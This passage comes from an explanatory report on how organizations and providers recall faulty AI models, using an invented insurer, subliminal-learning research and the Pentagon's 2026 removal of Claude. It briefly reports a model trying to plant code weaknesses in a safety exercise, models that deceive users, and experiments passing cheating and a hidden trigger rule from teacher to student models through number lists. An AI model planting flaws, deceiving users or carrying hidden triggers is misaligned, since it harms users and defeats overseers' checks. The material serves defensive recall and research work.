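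O'Brien and colleagues propose several ways to make it easier for a provider to decide to switch a model off. Contracts could allow for emergency shutdowns, so that providers don't restore a dangerous model early to meet a promise of constant service. Providers could share the losses through a mutual insurance fund, as shipowners do. They could also contact safety-critical customers first and keep the model running for them a little longer while they move to a backup. To do this for a hospital that uses the model through a vendor, the provider would need to learn of the hospital from the vendor's records or the hospital's own.

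## Carrying out a recall inside an organization

An organization that has deployed a bad model has work to do whether or not the provider switches it off. If the provider leaves the model running, the organization has to end each use itself. If the provider switches it off, the organization needs a replacement, and the organization's files still contain the model's earlier work.

Suppose the insurer uses example-2026-10-15, the unsafe version from the earlier example, in its customer-support tool and in many of its own programs. The invented provider, Example AI, keeps the version running for 30 days after its November 20 announcement so that customers can move to another version. The insurer's recall team then has to carry out nine steps and make a choice at each.

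| Step | Choice | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the notice and the version | Act on the first report, or wait for confirmation | The provider later names a different version, or another ID for the same one |
| Save the logs | Keep full prompts and answers, or only times, accounts and model names | Nobody can list the work the model did before the recall |
| Rank the uses | Start with the most harmful, or with the easiest to stop | The most dangerous uses are still running near the end |
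| Block at the gateway | Block immediately, or change over in an orderly way | Calls continue by another path, or people lose a service they need |
| Revoke keys | Revoke every key for the provider, or only some | Sound programs stop, or an unlisted key still works |
| Instruct vendors | Have the vendor change the model, or turn the feature off | The vendor's reply doesn't name a version |
| Substitute and retest | Use an older version, a newer one, another provider's model or no model | New kinds of error appear, or the original fault returns |
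| Grant exemptions | Allow a use to continue for a time, or refuse | The use is still running after its exemption expires |
| Confirm | Accept the owner's word, or check | Calls appear in the logs after the owner has reported the end |

### Confirming the notice and saving the logs

The team should check the notice with Example AI through a contact it already has, because someone could forge a notice to make the insurer shut down its software. In case the fault is severe, the team can immediately take steps that are easy to reverse, such as pausing an agent. It should change code only after Example AI has confirmed the version, to avoid disrupting sound programs. If the notice doesn't list the version's IDs and aliases, the team should ask for them.

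Saving the logs is urgent because many systems delete them on a schedule, and closing an account with a vendor may delete the vendor's records. Times, accounts and model names show where the version ran. Full prompts and answers are better for tracing bad work, but they contain customers' claims. The team could stop the automatic deletion of both kinds of record and let people read the prompts and answers only to check a particular claim. It should also ask vendors to save their logs. While the version is still running, the team can collect sample answers for fingerprint tests.

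### Deciding what to stop first

The possible harm depends on the fault, on what each use lets the model do, and on whether anyone checks the result in time to undo it. An agent that pays claims by itself could usually do more harm than a tool that drafts letters for a clerk. But if the model hides flaws in code, the programmers' tools may do the most harm.

Starting with the easy uses lets the team end many of them in a day, but it can make progress look better than it is. If 100 letter-drafting tools and five claim-paying agents use the bad version, the team could end 95 percent of the uses without stopping any of the agents.

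### Immediate block or orderly change

One rule at the insurer's model gateway can block every connected program from using the bad version. An immediate block is better when the model could do serious damage, or when people can do its work by hand for a while, as the insurer's clerks could by writing their own emails for a few days.

The choice is harder when blocking a model suddenly would be dangerous. Suppose a hospital uses the version to pick out urgent messages from patients, and it misses 10 of every 1,000 urgent messages. If the hospital blocked it tonight, the few nurses on duty would have to read every message in order, and they would reach 50 of every 1,000 urgent messages too late. The hospital would do better to keep using it until it had brought in more nurses or tested another model.

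That calculation is valid only if the bad version keeps making the same mistakes at the same rate. If the model deceives its users, its past error rate is a poor guide to its future errors, and the case for blocking it immediately is much stronger.

The team can also reduce the harm without a full block. For example, it could let an agent only suggest payments and require a person to approve each one. This keeps the service running, but it works only if the approvers have time to check the payments.

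A block can also fail without the gateway's log showing it. Staff who lose a tool may switch to a personal API key, so their calls stop passing through the gateway while DNS records still show traffic to the provider. A blocked program may also fall back to another model with the same fault.

### Keys, code and vendors

An API key often works for many of a provider's models, so revoking it can also stop programs that don't use the bad model. If the gateway can block one model version by name, the team can leave most keys active and revoke only those that bypass the gateway or whose purpose nobody can explain. Employees have to revoke their personal keys themselves.

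Merritt Baer of Enkrypt AI told VentureBeat that changing keys is "the easy part". Baer expects more trouble from model names written into programs, from assumptions in vendors' software and from agents' workflows. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) provides evidence on the first of these, using code changes on GitHub in which programmers moved away from models that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had retired. In 94 percent of cases, they had to edit the program itself, not only a settings file. In 26 percent, they had to edit three or more files, so a programmer who corrects one file may leave the old name in others.

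Most of these programmers also acted late. Kim estimates that 82 percent of the changes came after the provider shut the model down, and the median change came 39 days after the shutdown. Longer notice seems to help. When Anthropic gave 60 to 114 days' notice, 89 percent of the changes were late, compared with 13 percent when OpenAI gave a year's notice for its Assistants API. Some teams learned of a shutdown only from an error message, and a provider's email may not reach a team if a contractor opened the account.

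These figures don't mean that 82 percent of the programs broke, because many GitHub projects are inactive, and 45 percent of the late changes that Kim's coders checked were planned and mentioned no breakage. A company with paid staff may also respond faster. But the insurer shouldn't assume that emailing every owner will end most uses within 30 days. The insurer needs to set a date after which the gateway blocks the version, whether or not the owner has replied.

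For an embedded model, the insurer can ask the vendor to change the model, which keeps the feature working but leaves the insurer relying on the vendor's word. If there is a switch for the feature, turning it off is quicker and the insurer can see the result, but the clerks lose the feature. The instruction to the vendor should give the bad version's IDs and ask for four things:

- the date on which the vendor stopped using it
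- the exact version that replaced it
- any fallback or router that could still reach it
- a list of the insurer's work that it handled

If the vendor misses the deadline, the insurer should turn the feature off.

### Why a replacement needs new tests

A newer model with a better overall score can still be worse at a particular job. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) put 900 questions from public tests to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times each. They counted a newer model as reliably worse on a question only if the share of correct answers fell by at least 20 percentage points and the drop was unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-5.5 scored higher than GPT-5.4 on all three tests but was reliably worse on 5 to 8 percent of the questions. GPT-5.6 Sol was reliably worse than GPT-5.5 on 4 to 15 percent.

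Some of the decline was in formatting. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5 on following instructions, but almost all of the gap disappeared when Xu and Wu used a scoring method that forgave small differences in layout. Such differences could still break a program that reads the model's answers automatically, even if a clerk might not notice them. Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models still made mistakes, so the change would probably be smaller on an easier job. They also cite a study of smaller models in which asking each question once missed 42 percent of the reliable changes, so the insurer should run each test case many times.

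If the insurer goes back to an older version, it needs to test that version too, even though it has used it before. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) compares models that judge how well documents match a search. With one prompt, moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7 percent of the older model's correct judgments, while moving back lost 21.8 percent of the newer model's. The older version may still be the safest choice if it lacks the fault.

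The prompts, the instructions that a program sends to the model, may also need rewriting. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), a case study of a commercial question-answering product, points out that a model and its prompt are hard to judge separately. A good replacement might do badly only because the prompt suited the old model. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes how staff at the software company Tursio run a set of tests on the new model, rewrite the prompts for the tasks that fail, and repeat until every test passes. They then check the product's current workload. By the company's own account, the first migration took a couple of months, and the method cut this to a couple of weeks. Even two weeks is long in an urgent recall, which is a good reason to test a replacement in advance.

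In public projects, few programmers seem to run such tests. Kim found that only 4.5 percent of the messages describing the changes mentioned an evaluation or a test suite, although 11 percent of the changes added a line of code that checks results. Only about 8 percent of the programmers who named a new model had switched providers. Staying with the same provider is usually less work, but in a recall it increases the risk that the replacement has the same fault. The insurer should therefore test the replacement for that fault as well as for the quality of its work.

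### Trial shutdowns

An organization can practice losing a model. According to VentureBeat, Baer advises choosing the most important AI supplier and disabling its key in a staging environment, a copy of the organization's software used for testing. The team then watches for 48 hours and records what stops, what quietly gets worse and which errors its emergency plan doesn't cover. Baer expects the test to reveal dependencies that nobody knew about.

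If the insurer did this with the customer-support tool, the tool might show an error, as expected. A nightly report that counts customers' complaints might also come out empty, because it uses the tool's labels. The team would then know to replace both.

A trial shutdown can find hidden links between programs in the test environment, but only those that someone has copied there. It would miss the employee's script with the personal key, and disabling the insurer's key doesn't affect a vendor's calls. A program that runs once a month probably wouldn't run during the 48 hours. The trial also can't show how well clerks would manage on a busy day, or whether a replacement would do the work well.

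Some failures are easy to miss even during the trial. Kim estimates that about 8 percent of genuine migrations involved a silent failure, in which the program suppressed the error. One program that identified breeds returned "Golden Retriever" every time after its model was no longer available. Someone watching only for error messages would have thought it was working, so the team also has to read some of the output.

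A short planned shutdown in the real service would reveal more, because that service includes programs that nobody has listed. The shutdown could also harm customers, so it suits uses that people can do without for an hour.

### Exemptions and confirmation

Some owners will ask to keep using the bad version. A good reason is that losing it suddenly would be dangerous and no tested replacement is ready. But each exemption keeps the fault in use and gives other owners a reason to ask for one. The team should record who is responsible for the exempted use, what limits apply and when the exemption ends. Setting the gateway to block the version automatically on that date is safer than relying on a reminder, because the owner must then make a new case to continue.

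To confirm that a use has ended, the team can ask the owner or check the logs. Asking the owner is quick and may be enough for a low-risk use. For other uses, the team should watch the logs for longer than the program's usual cycle, which means more than a month for a monthly script. It should leave the block in place afterward, so that a refused call will show that some program still contains the old name.

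### What remains after the calls stop

By November 20 the insurer has more than five weeks of the bad version's work to deal with.

Code the model wrote keeps running after the model is removed. If the fault could have led the model to plant weaknesses, as Mythos 5 tried to do in AISI's exercise, someone has to review that code, starting with programs that handle money or personal data. Decisions may need review too. An insurer that used the model to help reject claims, for example, may have to decide them again and contact the customers. Checking everything is safest but may be impractical, so the team could start with a random sample and extend the review if it finds problems.

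Agents often save notes for use in later sessions, and a replacement model may read the bad model's notes and follow them. Deleting the notes removes this risk but also loses useful information, such as how a customer likes to receive letters. If the team keeps the notes, someone has to read them. Either way, the team should first save a copy for the investigation. It should also look for scheduled tasks and scripts that the agent created.

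If the insurer has fine-tuned the bad model, the fine-tuned version often has its own name, so a search for the original name may miss it. The team should treat it as affected until tests suggest otherwise. Replacing it takes a lot of work because the insurer has to fine-tune another model. Kim found that programs with fine-tuned models needed a median of 693 new lines of code, compared with six for programs that only sent prompts, though the fine-tuned group was small.

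### Can a model pass on a fault through its outputs?

The insurer may also have trained another model on the bad one's answers. Removing the answers that look wrong may not be enough, because of an effect called subliminal learning. Cloud and colleagues first showed it in 2025, and Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the method:

1. Researchers instruct a model, the teacher, to love cats, for example.
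2. The teacher continues lists of random numbers.
3. A filter removes everything except correctly formatted numbers.
4. The researchers fine-tune a second model, the student, on the lists.
5. They ask the student to name its favorite animal.

The student sometimes became much more likely to choose cats, although it had seen only numbers. In the original experiments, this happened when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when one came from GPT-4.1 and the other from Qwen. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found no transfer between Qwen and OLMo in either direction.

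In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) have since found some transfer between different models, though much weaker. With identical small models, 97 percent of the students became more likely to name the animal than every student in a comparison group, with a median rise of 35 percentage points. Between two model families, only 14 percent did, with a median rise of 2.5 points.

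The effect also depends on how people train and test the student. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a model using standing instructions that called it ChatGPT. The model mentioned wolves in 98 percent of its answers when tested with the same instructions, but in only 13 percent when tested with none, close to the original model's 9 percent. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of a small add-on known as a LoRA. But Tang and colleagues found the effect after training all the weights of a small model, so training all the weights doesn't always prevent it.

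Most of this research concerns harmless preferences. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested traits closer to the faults that might lead to a recall. The researchers steered a teacher model to cheat at a computer chess game and trained student models on lists of numbers it generated. The students tried to cheat in 58 percent of games, compared with 11 percent for the original model. Another student partly learned a hidden rule to answer in French when a prompt contained a woman's name. In both experiments, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word or number, which carry more information than the text alone. But a student trained on ordinary text unrelated to counting also improved at counting letters, from 27 to 60 percent correct.

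There are partial defenses. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (Yanagisawa, Gho et al., 2026) found that rewording the training examples often failed, and that keeping the student close to its base model early in training worked better. In tests with math solutions, the second method reduced the average rise in the animal's probability from 3.3 to 0.9 points, and the student still learned nearly as much math. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) notes that some other methods work only if the trainer knows which trait to prevent. After a recall, the insurer would know one trait, but perhaps not all of them. If the training data are gone, the method in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) may help, because it looks for acquired traits in the LoRA itself.

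None of these experiments used a model that its provider had recalled, so they can't show how often a real fault would spread. They still give the insurer reason to start with models that share a base with the bad one, and to test how those models behave instead of only reading their training data. If a model does important work, retraining it without the bad model's outputs is safer than relying on tests.

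### Withdrawn datasets that stayed in use

Removing the original model does little to remove its copies and the models derived from it. AI researchers have seen the same problem with datasets. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) summarizes a study by Peng and colleagues of three large image collections that their creators had withdrawn: DukeMTMC, MS-Celeb-1M and Tiny Images. DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M were still widely available through file-sharing sites and in altered versions. Published papers used the withdrawn datasets hundreds of times in the months afterward.

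Microsoft removed MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of celebrities' faces, from its website in June 2019. According to *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (2020), a group at Imperial College London offered a cleaned version as training data for a research competition that year, along with models already trained on it. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) cites a count of 21 GitHub projects that still used MS-Celeb-1M after Microsoft withdrew it. Some users may not have known about the withdrawal. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) notes that researchers often can't tell whether a dataset is still acceptable to use.

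Models trained on a dataset can also stay in use after it is withdrawn, because withdrawing the data does not change them. In December 2023, the creators of the image collection LAION-5B took it down after a researcher found child sexual abuse material in it, and they released a cleaned version in August 2024. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) notes that Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen had all been trained on parts of LAION-5B and had millions of users.

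A correction may also fail to reach people who hold a copy. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) estimates that one collection of scientific papers for AI training contains about 12,000 retracted papers. For 79 percent of a sample of the retracted health and biology papers, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction.

Anyone could download these datasets, so they are a better guide to published weights than to hosted models. But the insurer's own copies could last for the same reason. If someone has saved the bad model's answers in a shared folder called "training data", a colleague who hasn't heard of the recall may use them next year.

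### How complete is the recall?

Suppose the bad version is in wide use at the insurer. The team knows of 150 uses and has ended 145. It compared two of its searches and estimated that there are about 180 in all.

Reported completion = 145 / 150 = 97 percent

Estimated true completion = 145 / 180 = 81 percent

About 35 uses are still running, and the team is working on only five of them because it doesn't know where the other 30 are. The estimated total is likely between 160 and 200 uses, so the recall is between about 73 and 91 percent complete. If another 50 vendors' products use the bad version without the insurer's knowledge, completion is 145 out of 230, or 63 percent.

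Exemptions can make the report look even better. If the team exempted the remaining five uses and left them out of the total, it could report 100 percent. The report should give the number of exempted uses separately and count them as still running.

Official rates for physical products are mostly lower than either of the insurer's figures:

| Recalls | Completion rate | What the rate covers |
|---|---|---|
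| Cars from major makers, 2010–2022 | 61% | Vehicles remedied by the fifth quarterly report |
| US consumer products, fiscal years 2014–2016 | 65% | Products corrected at makers, distributors, stores and homes |
| The insurer's report | 97% | Known uses |
| The insurer's estimate | 81% | Known uses and the estimated missing ones |

The car figure comes from NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) and covers an earlier period than the 73.4 percent average for 2024 recalls. The consumer product figure comes from 865 closed cases at CPSC, the US consumer product regulator (Williams, *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report*, 2018). Rates are much lower for some products. The nonprofit Kids in Danger found that owners or sellers had returned, repaired or destroyed only 22 percent of the children's items recalled in 2022, according to WSB-TV. That figure is less certain,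 because only 34 of the group's 96 requests for companies' records produced enough data (Kids in Danger, *Recall Reality Report*, 2024).

The insurer's 97 percent is not comparable with the car rate because it leaves out every use the insurer hasn't found. A carmaker knows roughly how many cars it built with a defect, so its rate accounts for cars whose owners never respond. The estimate of 81 percent is a fairer comparison, although stopping a program on a company's own servers is easier than persuading a stranger to visit a dealer.

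Official rates can be inaccurate. NHTSA excludes cars that a manufacturer reports as exported, stolen, scrapped or otherwise unavailable, but it can't independently check those numbers. GAO's *Consumer Product Safety Commission* reports that nearly 40 percent of firms did not consistently send the monthly progress reports they had agreed to provide. The rate for consumer products can also be too low, because someone who throws away a cheap recalled toy has removed the danger but isn't counted as having used the remedy. Similarly, an employee might hear about the insurer's recall and delete a script without telling anyone.

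Two findings from these recalls could help the insurer end more uses of the bad version. Williams reports that contacting buyers directly works best, which supports writing to each owner at the insurer by name instead of posting a general notice. According to NHTSA, about 80 percent of the cars got the repair when carmakers told owners within 60 days that it was available, compared with about 50 percent when owners had to wait a year. Other differences between the recalls may explain part of the gap, but an owner at the insurer is also more likely to give up the bad version if a tested replacement is ready.

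## The Pentagon's removal of Claude in 2026

The largest known attempt by a customer to remove an AI model began on February 27, 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the US military would stop using Anthropic's products. Anthropic had no access to the copies of Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks, so it couldn't switch them off the way it switched off Fable 5 in June. Military staff and contractors had to find and replace each use. According to the official account, this took about seven months.

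### A dispute over contract terms

The Pentagon's removal of Claude followed a disagreement over how it could be used, not a test that found a fault in it. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Vincent (2026) reports in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision...* that it was the first of the most advanced commercial models to run on highly restricted classified networks. Anthropic's terms prohibited its use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In fall 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead.

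Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that current law did not account for how much surveillance AI makes possible. Pentagon officials replied that the law already prohibited the uses Anthropic feared, and that no supplier should have a veto over military decisions. When Anthropic refused, Hegseth declared the company a "supply-chain risk", a legal label meant for suppliers through which an adversary could sabotage military systems.

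Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, set out the reasons in a four-page memo. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. The government later backed away from this argument and, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Its remaining worry was that Anthropic could tamper with a new version before delivering it. The closest thing to a malfunction in the case occurred in 2025, when a commercial Claude model refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

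The order applied to a company rather than a model version, so every Claude model had to be removed and nobody had to work out which snapshot a tool was running. Each use was easier to judge than in a recall of one bad version, but there were more uses to find.

### How the deadline moved

| Date in 2026 | Event | Date for ending use |
|---|---|---|
| February 27 | Hegseth announces the ban and allows six months | August 27 |
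| March 6 | Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, allows 180 days | September 2 |
| April 2 | Davies issues a nearly identical memo with a new 180 days | September 29 |
| May 21 | The Air Force issues its own order | No new date reported |
| July 9 | The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) tells contractors to report their use by August 1 | September 1 |
| September 10 | Michael estimates that about 90 percent of the classified work has moved | End of September |
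| Early October | The official position is that use has ended | |

Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) describes the memos that document much of this sequence. The Air Force took 49 days to turn Davies's April memo into an order of less than one page. AFRL sent its July notice 49 days after that, although some of its contractors had heard earlier. A contractor that first learned of the deadline from the notice had lost 98 of the 180 days. It had 23 days left to find every use and 54 to remove it. In an urgent recall, an organization could avoid much of this delay by writing to contractors directly on the first day instead of waiting for each level to draft its own instructions.

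Civilian agencies moved much faster, because President Trump had told them to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. On the day of the announcement, the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs shared services for other agencies, suspended Claude on its AI platform, and the government's personnel office blocked access. By the end of the following week, the Treasury's systems no longer offered Claude. These actions show how quickly an organization can block a service it knows about, but they don't show that the agencies had found every use. On March 2, the health department was still telling staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives".

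### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had invoked two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin issued an injunction on March 26 barring the government from enforcing Trump's and Hegseth's announcements and the designation under one of the laws. The injunction took effect on April 2, and GSA restored Claude for civilian agencies the next day.

The military's removal of Claude continued after the injunction. Lin had expressly left the Pentagon free to switch lawfully to other AI suppliers, and the designation under the other law was still in force. Davies issued the second memo on the day the injunction took effect. It differed from the first mainly in no longer describing Anthropic as an unacceptable supply-chain risk. The timing suggests that the Pentagon wanted to justify the removal by its ordinary freedom to choose suppliers.

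On April 8 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the other designation. In the ruling, as quoted by MeriTalk, the court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference with military procurement "during an active military conflict".

The final rulings conflicted too. On August 27 Lin held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing it. On September 25 the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. Reuters reports that the majority found the designation reasonable and rejected the retaliation claim. The judges were concerned that an overly restricted model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail. According to a quotation in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the ruling covers use of Claude in the Pentagon's systems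 "by the Department or its contractors".

Anthropic has since asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, as *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October. In late November, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) said the court would probably agree to rehear it.

Neither court stopped contractors from removing Claude, but the lawsuits gave them a reason to wait. Breaking Defense pointed out that a judge could order agencies and contractors to undo much of the work. A company that rebuilt its software in May might have regretted it in August, when Lin ruled for Anthropic. Nobody has measured how much delay this caused, though a recall for a proven safety fault would probably face less.

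### How contractors had to certify

Davies's March memo gave contracting officers 30 days to notify contractors, who then had to certify full compliance by the 180-day deadline (Alper, 2026, *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says*). AFRL asked its contractors to search all their systems for Anthropic's products and services and report what they found on an online form. Breaking Defense describes no inspection to check the answers.

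Even a careful contractor could be wrong about whether it used Claude if a supplier's product called the model without the contractor's knowledge. Microsoft's Copilot is a likely example, because Anthropic's models are on by default for most commercial customers. The Jerusalem Post reports that after the designation, Microsoft's lawyers concluded that the company could keep offering Claude to customers "other than the Department of War" (the administration's name for the Defense Department). A contractor with an ordinary commercial account could therefore have used Claude to write a report for the Pentagon without choosing it.

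The word "full" made certification especially hard. Suppose a contractor uses 40 software products on a defense contract, and all 40 suppliers say their products don't use Claude. If each answer has a 98 percent chance of being right and the errors are unrelated, the chance that all 40 are right is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45 percent. A contractor that certified full compliance in good faith would have about a 55 percent chance of being wrong.

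Franklin Turner, a lawyer for government contractors, told Reuters that it is "really hard for most vendors to certify" that they have removed a company from their entire supply chain. Turner cited open-source code that Anthropic wrote, which may be in a program that never calls a model. Alex Major, quoted by Turner's law firm, McCarter & English, advised contractors to analyze their supply chains thoroughly and document a plan instead of rushing.

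The threat of punishment gives a contractor a strong reason to search for Claude, but it may also discourage the contractor from looking closely at suppliers once it has their written denials.

### Which uses counted

Contractors also disagreed about what they had to remove. Hegseth's announcement barred anyone who did business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even in work for civilian customers. The Pentagon later limited the ban to work on defense contracts, but some uses were still hard to classify.

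Several companies described the problem around the start of April in Nextgov/FCW's *Vendors struggle to navigate the Anthropic ban's fallout*. One of them, Labrynth, which makes AI software for permits and compliance, had built its products on Claude and moved them to Google's Gemini after Trump's order. But its own staff kept using Claude to write code and design prototypes, and Harold Schultz Neto, its head of product and AI, worried that the government might forbid that too. Someone else in the industry said that companies might use Claude only to review code or test its security, so that the product they delivered contained no model. Companies most often asked whether anyone had seen official guidance, and so far no one had.

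Government lawyers had given a partial answer in Lin's court. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a law firm's analysis, reports their position that the designation before that court would not stop a contractor from using Claude as a tool to write software for a military system, and would not apply to work in which Anthropic was not a formal subcontractor. But the lawyers were describing only one of the two designations, and they added that the Pentagon could still forbid such uses in another way. In its July notice, AFRL used much broader wording and asked for the removal of "all products and services provided by Anthropic".

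A safety recall would have to settle this question, because code that a bad model wrote can stay in use after the model is removed. The lawyers' exception also fits poorly with the government's fear of sabotage, because a sabotaged model could damage a military system through the code it wrote.

### Exemptions

Davies told commanders to start with the most critical systems. According to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*, these included systems for nuclear weapons, ballistic missile defense and cyber warfare. Davies alone could grant an exemption, and only for "mission-critical activities directly supporting national security operations where no viable alternative exists". A unit requesting an exemption also had to submit a plan for reducing the risk.

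These conditions are sensible, partly because a single person made the decisions and the inconvenience of changing models was not enough to get a unit an exemption. But the systems that commanders had to deal with first were also the most likely to qualify for one. A general who relied on Claude to analyze intelligence, for example, could argue equally well for removing it immediately or for keeping it.

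Turner expected "a flurry of waiver requests". There is no public count of how many waivers Davies granted or how many remain in force, so nobody outside the Pentagon can tell whether the claim that use has ended covers exempted uses.

### Replacing Claude in Maven

The best-documented case is the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that helps the military analyze intelligence and choose targets. Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* reports that Maven used multiple prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. One source expected that Palantir would have to replace the model and rebuild parts of the software. Palantir's Maven-related contracts were potentially worth more than $1 billion, so it had the money and a strong reason to do the work.

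The military was also using Claude in the war with Iran, mainly to go through large numbers of intelligence reports. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS News that the military was processing roughly a thousand potential targets a day, with AI doing analysis that used to take days. Suddenly blocking Claude would have returned that work to human analysts during the war.

The Pentagon also had no replacement ready. Anthropic was the only AI company with models on its classified systems when the ban began. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports that on March 17 Cameron Stanley, who runs the Pentagon's digital and AI office, expected it to take over a month before the Iran operations could begin to move off Claude. Michael later said that relying on a single model was a mistake, regardless of the dispute.

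A Pentagon technologist quoted by Air Force Times said colleagues were "slow-rolling" the move away from Claude because they were still building automated workflows with it. Developers were frustrated because they would lose their existing agents. Every workflow built after the ban added to the work of removing Claude, which is a good reason to forbid new uses on the first day of a recall, even if old ones have to continue for a while.

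Accounts differ on when Claude left Maven. Michael told reporters on September 10 that all of the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*), but sources told the BBC that Claude was still in Maven in late September.

One account may be wrong. Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic and had an interest in showing that the Pentagon could do without it, while the BBC's sources may have known only part of the system. Both accounts could also be right if Michael meant that most users had a new main model and the BBC's sources meant that some workflows still used the old one. Different parts of the military may have switched at different times. *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* (Rozouvan and Barton, 2026) reports that a Marine Corps official had already said on March 20 that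 the Marines would not use Claude in Maven. Three days earlier, Stanley had said that the wider change had yet to start.

The Pentagon could use the request logs from each network where Maven runs to determine whether the system had stopped using Claude entirely by September. Without those logs, it is safer to conclude only that Maven had mostly moved to other models by then.

### How much Claude was left

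Michael's 90 percent estimate has a similar weakness. He gave it orally and did not say whether it counted systems, users or requests. Ten percent of systems could account for very little use or for the most important work. The estimate also covered the military's classified systems, not contractors' offices, and could include only the uses officials knew about.

One US official told Vincent that they were paying for Claude privately and could do in 20 minutes at home what took four hours on government systems. The removal would not reach this private use. It isn't clear whether the official was using Claude for government work. If so, the ban may have pushed some use onto home computers, where the Pentagon couldn't see it.

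Parts of the government were adopting a new Anthropic model during the removal. Lin's order cites news reports from April that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun using Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding security flaws. Officials who said that use had ended would therefore have to specify whether they were including that agency.

### What the case shows about a safety recall

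Seven months is a poor estimate of how long a safety recall would take. Hegseth allowed six months from the start, which would have made little sense if Claude had been giving dangerous answers. The war made an immediate block risky, and the lawsuits gave people a reason to delay. A proven fault would have given commanders more reason to accept a worse service for a few weeks and staff more reason to stop building on the old model.

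In other ways the Pentagon had an easier job than most organizations would. It could write the ban into all current and future contracts. Contractors also feared suspension from all federal work, according to Nextgov/FCW. The insurer could ask the maker of its claims software which model it uses, but it could hardly threaten to end that company's business. Anthropic had also offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers, and it kept providing Claude in the meantime.

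Even with these powers, the Pentagon depended on what contractors reported about themselves. An organization that orders its suppliers to remove a model may therefore still not know whether they have.

The Pentagon could learn more by inspecting a random sample of the contractors that certified compliance. If inspectors checked 100 of them thoroughly and found no use of Claude, the true share still using it would probably be below about 3 percent. If they found eight contractors still using it, the Pentagon would know it had to keep searching. The inspectors would also need access to the contractors' suppliers to catch embedded models.
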